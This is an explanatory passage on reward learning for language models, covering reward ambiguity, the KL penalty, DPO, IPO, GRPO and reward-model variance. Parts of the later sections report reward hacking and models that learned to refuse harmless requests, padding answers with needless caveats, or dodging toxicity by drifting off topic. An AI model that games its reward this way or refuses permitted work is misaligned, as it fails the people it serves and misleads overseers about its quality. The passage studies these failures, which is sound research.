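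They tested four settings of the two examples with a simulated rater. Standard training did not find the optimal policy in any of them, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. The one failure was in the first example, where ambiguity remained. One of the three successes was also in that example, and they attribute it to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about a few features. For simplicity, it has raters score each result. The ambiguity depends on what the raters believe about the results, not on their scores. It disappears if the true features of every possible result are weighted sums of the features that raters perceived in the results they scored.

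For example, suppose a rater scores four pieces of code on security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a security flaw, but the rater doesn't notice a security flaw in any of the four. The scores then determine the rewards for the other three features but not for security flaws, so a reward function that favours insecure code fits the scores as well as one that penalises it. Adding a fifth piece of code in which the rater notices a security flaw removes the ambiguity.

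This example matches the mathematical sense of "degenerate" almost exactly. Suppose the rater perceives the overlooked flaw with strength δ, where 1 means full recognition. If x is the reward for a flaw, the scores imply δx = b, where b is the score for this piece of code minus the known reward for its validity. This equation has exactly one solution for every δ above zero, but at δ = 0, b is also 0 and every x is a solution. The extra solutions are not trivial rewards, since some reward insecure code and others penalize it. When δ is near zero, the inferred reward is very sensitive to scoring errors. At δ = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the rater's score changes the inferred reward by 10.

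## From a learned reward to a language model's behaviour

Once developers have fitted a reward model, they train the language model to write answers that score well under it. Human comparisons do not determine certain constants in the reward, but these mostly cancel during this training. Other gaps in the data can cause behaviour nobody wanted.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which has usually already learned from examples of good answers. If the language model simply maximised the reward, it would always give the highest-scoring answer, even where the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt x, the trained model π maximises

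E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer drawn from π and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

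β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. The best model's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. If the reference model is uniform, this is the softmax policy of an entropy-regularised agent with temperature β.

Adding any function of the prompt to the reward multiplies every term by the same factor, and Z(x) by that factor too, so nothing changes. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often:

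| Rewards | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ln 3 and 0 | 75% and 25% | 99.998% and 0.002% |
| ln 3 + 10 and 10 | 75% and 25% | 99.998% and 0.002% |
| 10 and 10 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

When the reward is constant, as in the last row, every policy would be optimal without the penalty. The penalty makes the reference model the only optimal policy, so training on this trivial reward wastes effort but leaves the model unchanged.

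An observer who knows both models and β can also invert the formula to find that the reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus an arbitrary function of the prompt. This is Cao and colleagues' formula for a single decision, with the reference model in place of uniform choice. The solution set again has one dimension per prompt, plus one for the scale if β is unknown and the two models differ. A constant reward is a solution only if the two models are identical.

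### Training without a reward model

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. If one writes the reward as β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x) and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model, Z(x) cancels, because people compare answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that contains only the two models:

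−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] ),

where y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Minimising this loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The method's name is usually shortened to DPO.

DPO depends on the non-uniqueness of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and lead to the same optimal model. DPO therefore needs to find only one member of the right class, and it picks the one for which Z(x) = 1. For the two answers with rewards ln 3 and 0 and β = 1, Z is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so DPO's version subtracts ln 2 from each reward and gives 0.41 and −0.69. If the original rewards are both 10 higher, the results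 are the same. If the original reward depends only on the prompt, DPO's version is zero everywhere.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual two-stage method. Its summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of GPT-4's judgements, compared with 57% for the two-stage method. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

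### Near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues objected in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (October 2023) that when judgements are unanimous, the best-fitting gap between two rewards is infinite. This gap outweighs the penalty whatever the value of β, so the optimal model never gives the losing answer.

Small samples make this common. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 80% of the time. With an even reference model and β = 1, the trained model should then give the first answer 80% of the time. But in a sample of three judgements, there is a 51% chance that all three favour the first answer. When they do, DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability of the second answer approaches zero.

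The two-stage method has the same optimum in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it works better in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. For example, the penalty on squared rewards in the previous section held the reward gap to 2.1 when its weight was 0.1. With that gap, the trained language model would give the preferred answer 89% of the time. The reward model's imperfect fit thus protects the language model, and DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

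Their remedy, IPO, defines an answer's reward as its probability of beating a random answer from the model that produced the data. This is a weighted version of the Borda count. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty still has an effect. If the model that produced the data gives two answers half the time each and people always prefer the first, the first wins 75% of the time (counting a tie with itself as half a win) and the second 25%. Their rewards therefore differ by 0.5, and the trained model gives the first answer 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

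They also prove that IPO's loss has a single optimal model. The loss is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to all the scores from which the language model computes its probabilities. This shift doesn't change the probabilities, so it is as harmless as a constant reward.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes changing the penalty to one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a model moves towards answers that the reference model rarely gives. For example, if a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives with probability 1 in 1,000, KL is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

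Other researchers drop the reward. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) describes a shift towards methods that treat preferences as a game and look for a model that no other model beats on average. These methods can handle cyclic preferences, which no reward can represent.

### Where the constants matter

Constants can still cause trouble when developers use the scores for other purposes, such as keeping only answers that score above 2 or finding the prompts on which a model scores worst. These uses are unreliable if people only compared answers to the same prompt, because each prompt's scores then include their own arbitrary constant. For the same reason, the correlation between learned and true rewards across prompts can be low even if the learned reward is correct for each prompt.

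Learned rewards can be less reliable for scoring single answers than for comparing pairs, even without separate constants for each prompt. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used pairs of texts to infer a reward that depended only on the text. They then also used it with one fixed threshold to label single texts as toxic. Its probabilities were consistently better calibrated (closer to the observed frequencies) for pairs than for single texts.

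Adding several rewards together with fixed weights is safe, because the arbitrary constant in each reward shifts every answer's total by the same amount. Other ways of combining rewards are not safe, because the constants can change which answer wins. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and answer B scores 1 and 2. If the combined reward is the lower of the two scores, B wins by 1 to 0. Safety scores that were all 5 higher would fit the same comparisons, but A would then win by 3 to 1.

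A constant bonus for each word, unlike one for each answer, favours longer answers. A bonus of 0.01 per word gives a 300-word answer 2 more reward than a 100-word answer, which multiplies its odds relative to the shorter answer by 7.4 at β = 1. The same effect made imitation learners prolong their episodes.

Finally, adding a constant to every reward can make training noisier. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the first. A simple form of reinforcement learning samples one answer, then adds half its reward to the parameter if it was the first answer and subtracts half its reward if it was the second. With rewards of ln 3 and 0, the changes are 0.55 and 0, with an average of 0.27. If both rewards are 10 higher, the changes are 5.55 and −5. The average is still 0.27, but the standard deviation is about 19 times as large. Rafailov and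 colleagues suggest this noise as a possible cause of instability in the two-stage method. Developers usually reduce it by subtracting an estimate of the average reward for the prompt, a step DPO does not need.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The average change in this example is a quarter of the gap between the two rewards. If the gap were 0.01, training would still favour the right answer, but about 110 times more slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in general in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Their key quantity is the reward variance, or how much the reward varies among the answers the language model actually gives to a prompt. Adding a constant to the reward does not change this variance, which is zero exactly when all of those answers have the same reward.

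Their Theorem 1 shows that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem holds however accurately the reward model ranks answers. A reward model might rank every possible answer correctly but give almost the same score to all the answers that the language model is likely to produce. Theorem 2 shows that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slow. It also shows that training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost all pairs of answers wrongly, if it gives a high score to one good answer.

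The variance also depends on the language model. A reward model that singles out one excellent answer is useful to a language model that sometimes gives that answer, but its reward is nearly constant for one that almost never does. The best reward model for one starting model may therefore be a poor one for another (Theorem 3).

To test this, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on comparisons labelled with it. The five differed in how many of the prompts came with answers from Pythia-2.8B, the language model the rewards would later be used to train. A sixth reward was the true reward with the gaps between answers' scores reduced but their order unchanged. The researchers put all the rewards on the same scale, so the sixth differed from the true reward by more than a constant factor.

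| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

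Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the prompts, some of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is partly a result of the design.

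High variance does not make up for a wrong ranking. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. With longer training, gains from the learned rewards also levelled off earlier than those from the true reward, and could reverse.

### Groups of answers with equal rewards

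A popular training method makes the problem of low variance easy to see. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to every reward for the prompt. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case, so the rewards in the group have no effect on training.

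The method thus needs a special rule for constant rewards, just as STARC distances do. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. So do rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.999, but four rewards of 1 give advantages of 0. Many implementations add a small number to the denominator, which smooths this jump only when the gaps between rewards are very small. Unless the advantages are all zero, the rewards that produce them form a two-dimensional set, because one can shift and rescale the rewards without changing the advantages. If the advantages are all zero, the rewards must be equal, so one can only shift them and the set has one dimension.

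Equal rewards are common when a program marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0). If the language model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, all G answers get the same mark with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these groups silent. Their expected share is:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
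| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

The reward function separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so it is not trivial. It is constant only on the answers the model gave. Training treats a group of eight right answers the same as a group of eight wrong ones, although the model has much more to learn when all eight are wrong.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a possible example. GRPO showed no learning on a set of 30 prompts but did learn after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. With 30 prompts, each came up about 80 times. Once all the answers to a prompt earned the same reward, the prompt stopped contributing to learning, even if every answer was unsafe. Only the KL penalty still acted on that group of answers, pulling the model back towards the reference model as it would under a constant reward. The researchers did not report how many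 groups had identical rewards, so this explanation fits the result but is not established.

Larger groups help but require generating more answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that a group needs roughly 1/(8εp(1 − p)) answers, where p is the success rate, to come within a fraction ε of the training signal from a very large group. For ε = 5%, this is about 28 answers at a success rate of 10% and about 250 at 1%.

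Other remedies change which groups the model learns from or what it compares them with:

- DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups. This saves no sampling, because one has to generate the answers to find out that their rewards are equal.
- *ThinkPrior* estimates the difficulty of prompts before any sampling and favours those with a success rate near 50%, where silent groups are rarest.
- *LEEPS* (2026), which calls the prompt of a silent group "trivial", chooses prompts with mixed results while also exploring those whose usefulness is still uncertain.
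- *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the correct answer to groups in which every answer is wrong, which restores the contrast.
- *BV-Blend* (2026) uses baselines from earlier in training. If the model used to solve a prompt 60% of the time, eight right answers are then better than expected and can still have an effect.

Dr. GRPO, another variant, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This removes the jump near constant rewards, but silent groups remain silent.

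### Reward models that disagree on new answers

The trivial and nearly trivial rewards discussed so far slow training or stop it. To train the model in a wrong direction, a reward must rank some answers to the same prompt wrongly, and rewards that do this can also fit the data.

In the previous section's example of three answers, people prefer A to B 75% of the time and nobody has compared C with either. The rewards that fit these preferences are ln 3 for A, 0 for B and any number c for C, up to a shared constant. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and β = 1, the trained model gives C 0.2% of the time if c = −5, 20% if c = 0, and 97% if c = 5. These percentages vary widely with c, the second free dimension, but don't depend on the constant shared by all three rewards.

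A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from the answers it has seen, and the result depends partly on chance. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The models' scores for the same answer varied widely. Part of this variation may come from the free constants, which do not affect the optimal language model.

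They propose a stronger penalty for moving towards answers whose scores are uncertain. In a simulation with three answers, ordinary training made the model worse than a random choice in 39% of runs, and the new penalty reduced this to 0.15%. (Their formula for the optimal model multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/(βσ²)), where σ² is the variance of the answer's score. This cannot be exact when σ² differs between answers, because adding 10 to every reward would change the result. The exact solution first subtracts from all the rewards a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.)

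Ordinary tests may reveal little about a reward model. In Razin and colleagues' table, the reward models trained with 50%, 25% and 0% of the language model's own answers had almost the same accuracy on other answers, between 75.4% and 76.2%, but their accuracy on the language model's own answers was 64.0%, 61.6% and 58.7%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other answers but low accuracy on the language model's own trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while the true one stagnates or falls.

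A reward model's scores also depend on its base model, the language model it is built from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models scored the answers of eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the answers of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a case in which this kind of disagreement changed behaviour. The researchers trained language models with a reward model for harmlessness, then scored the answers with a second reward model. When harmlessness had a high weight, the language models refused harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The first reward model gave these refusals positive scores and the second gave them negative ones. A constant difference between the reward models could explain the change of sign, but it would not explain why training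 produced refusals, so the first reward model must have ranked refusing above answering. The problem did not arise on a data set of harmful prompts, so testing only on such prompts would have missed it.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models that have already had this training, to find out what it rewarded. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) take one answer from the trained model and four from the model it started from, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The ideal network's scores equal log(π/π_ref) plus any function of the prompt. If the language model's training reached its optimum, these scores equal the true reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt.

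Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. They then trained the starting model again with the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the originally trained model's in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. They acknowledge that other rewards could explain the same model, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour.

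Next, they split the recovered reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in known cases of reward hacking. In a model biased towards long answers, they found 22 such features, including restatement, padding and needless caveats. In an overcautious model, they found 19, mostly stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Penalising such features reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful prompts rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. All of these features distinguish between answers to the same prompt, so excluding trivial rewards would not have removed them. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of a given kind of hacking, which makes it less useful for kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

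A recovered reward can classify well and still be far from the true one. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that a learned reward ranked wrongly or almost equally. They studied models trained to avoid toxic text, with a known toxicity classifier as the true reward. The version that best recognised toxic text had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary method (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). But its STARC distance from the true reward was larger, at 0.82 compared with 0.71. A version that used toxicity labels to find the difficult pairs had the smallest distance, 0.63, but its F1 score was no better than the ordinary method's.

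Patel and colleagues prove that requiring a larger margin on difficult pairs shrinks the set of fitting rewards. However, multiplying any excluded reward by a large enough number makes it satisfy the new margin, so the requirement rules out small rewards but doesn't rule out any ranking of answers. Any practical benefit must come from how training weighs the pairs when it cannot satisfy them all. A small language model retrained with their reward did produce toxic text less often, about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the ordinary method and 4% for the true reward.

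Bou and colleagues used the Bayesian approach, which gives a distribution over rewards. They split their pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which fell from −196 after one round to −897 after all five. The log-determinant sums the log-variances of all the reward's weights, so it can fall a long way while a few directions in weight space remain almost as uncertain as before.

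A more direct test was to retrain the starting model with the average reward from each round. Rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly, and it ended up more toxic than the models trained on later rewards. A constant reward would not have caused these problems, because the starting model is its optimum.
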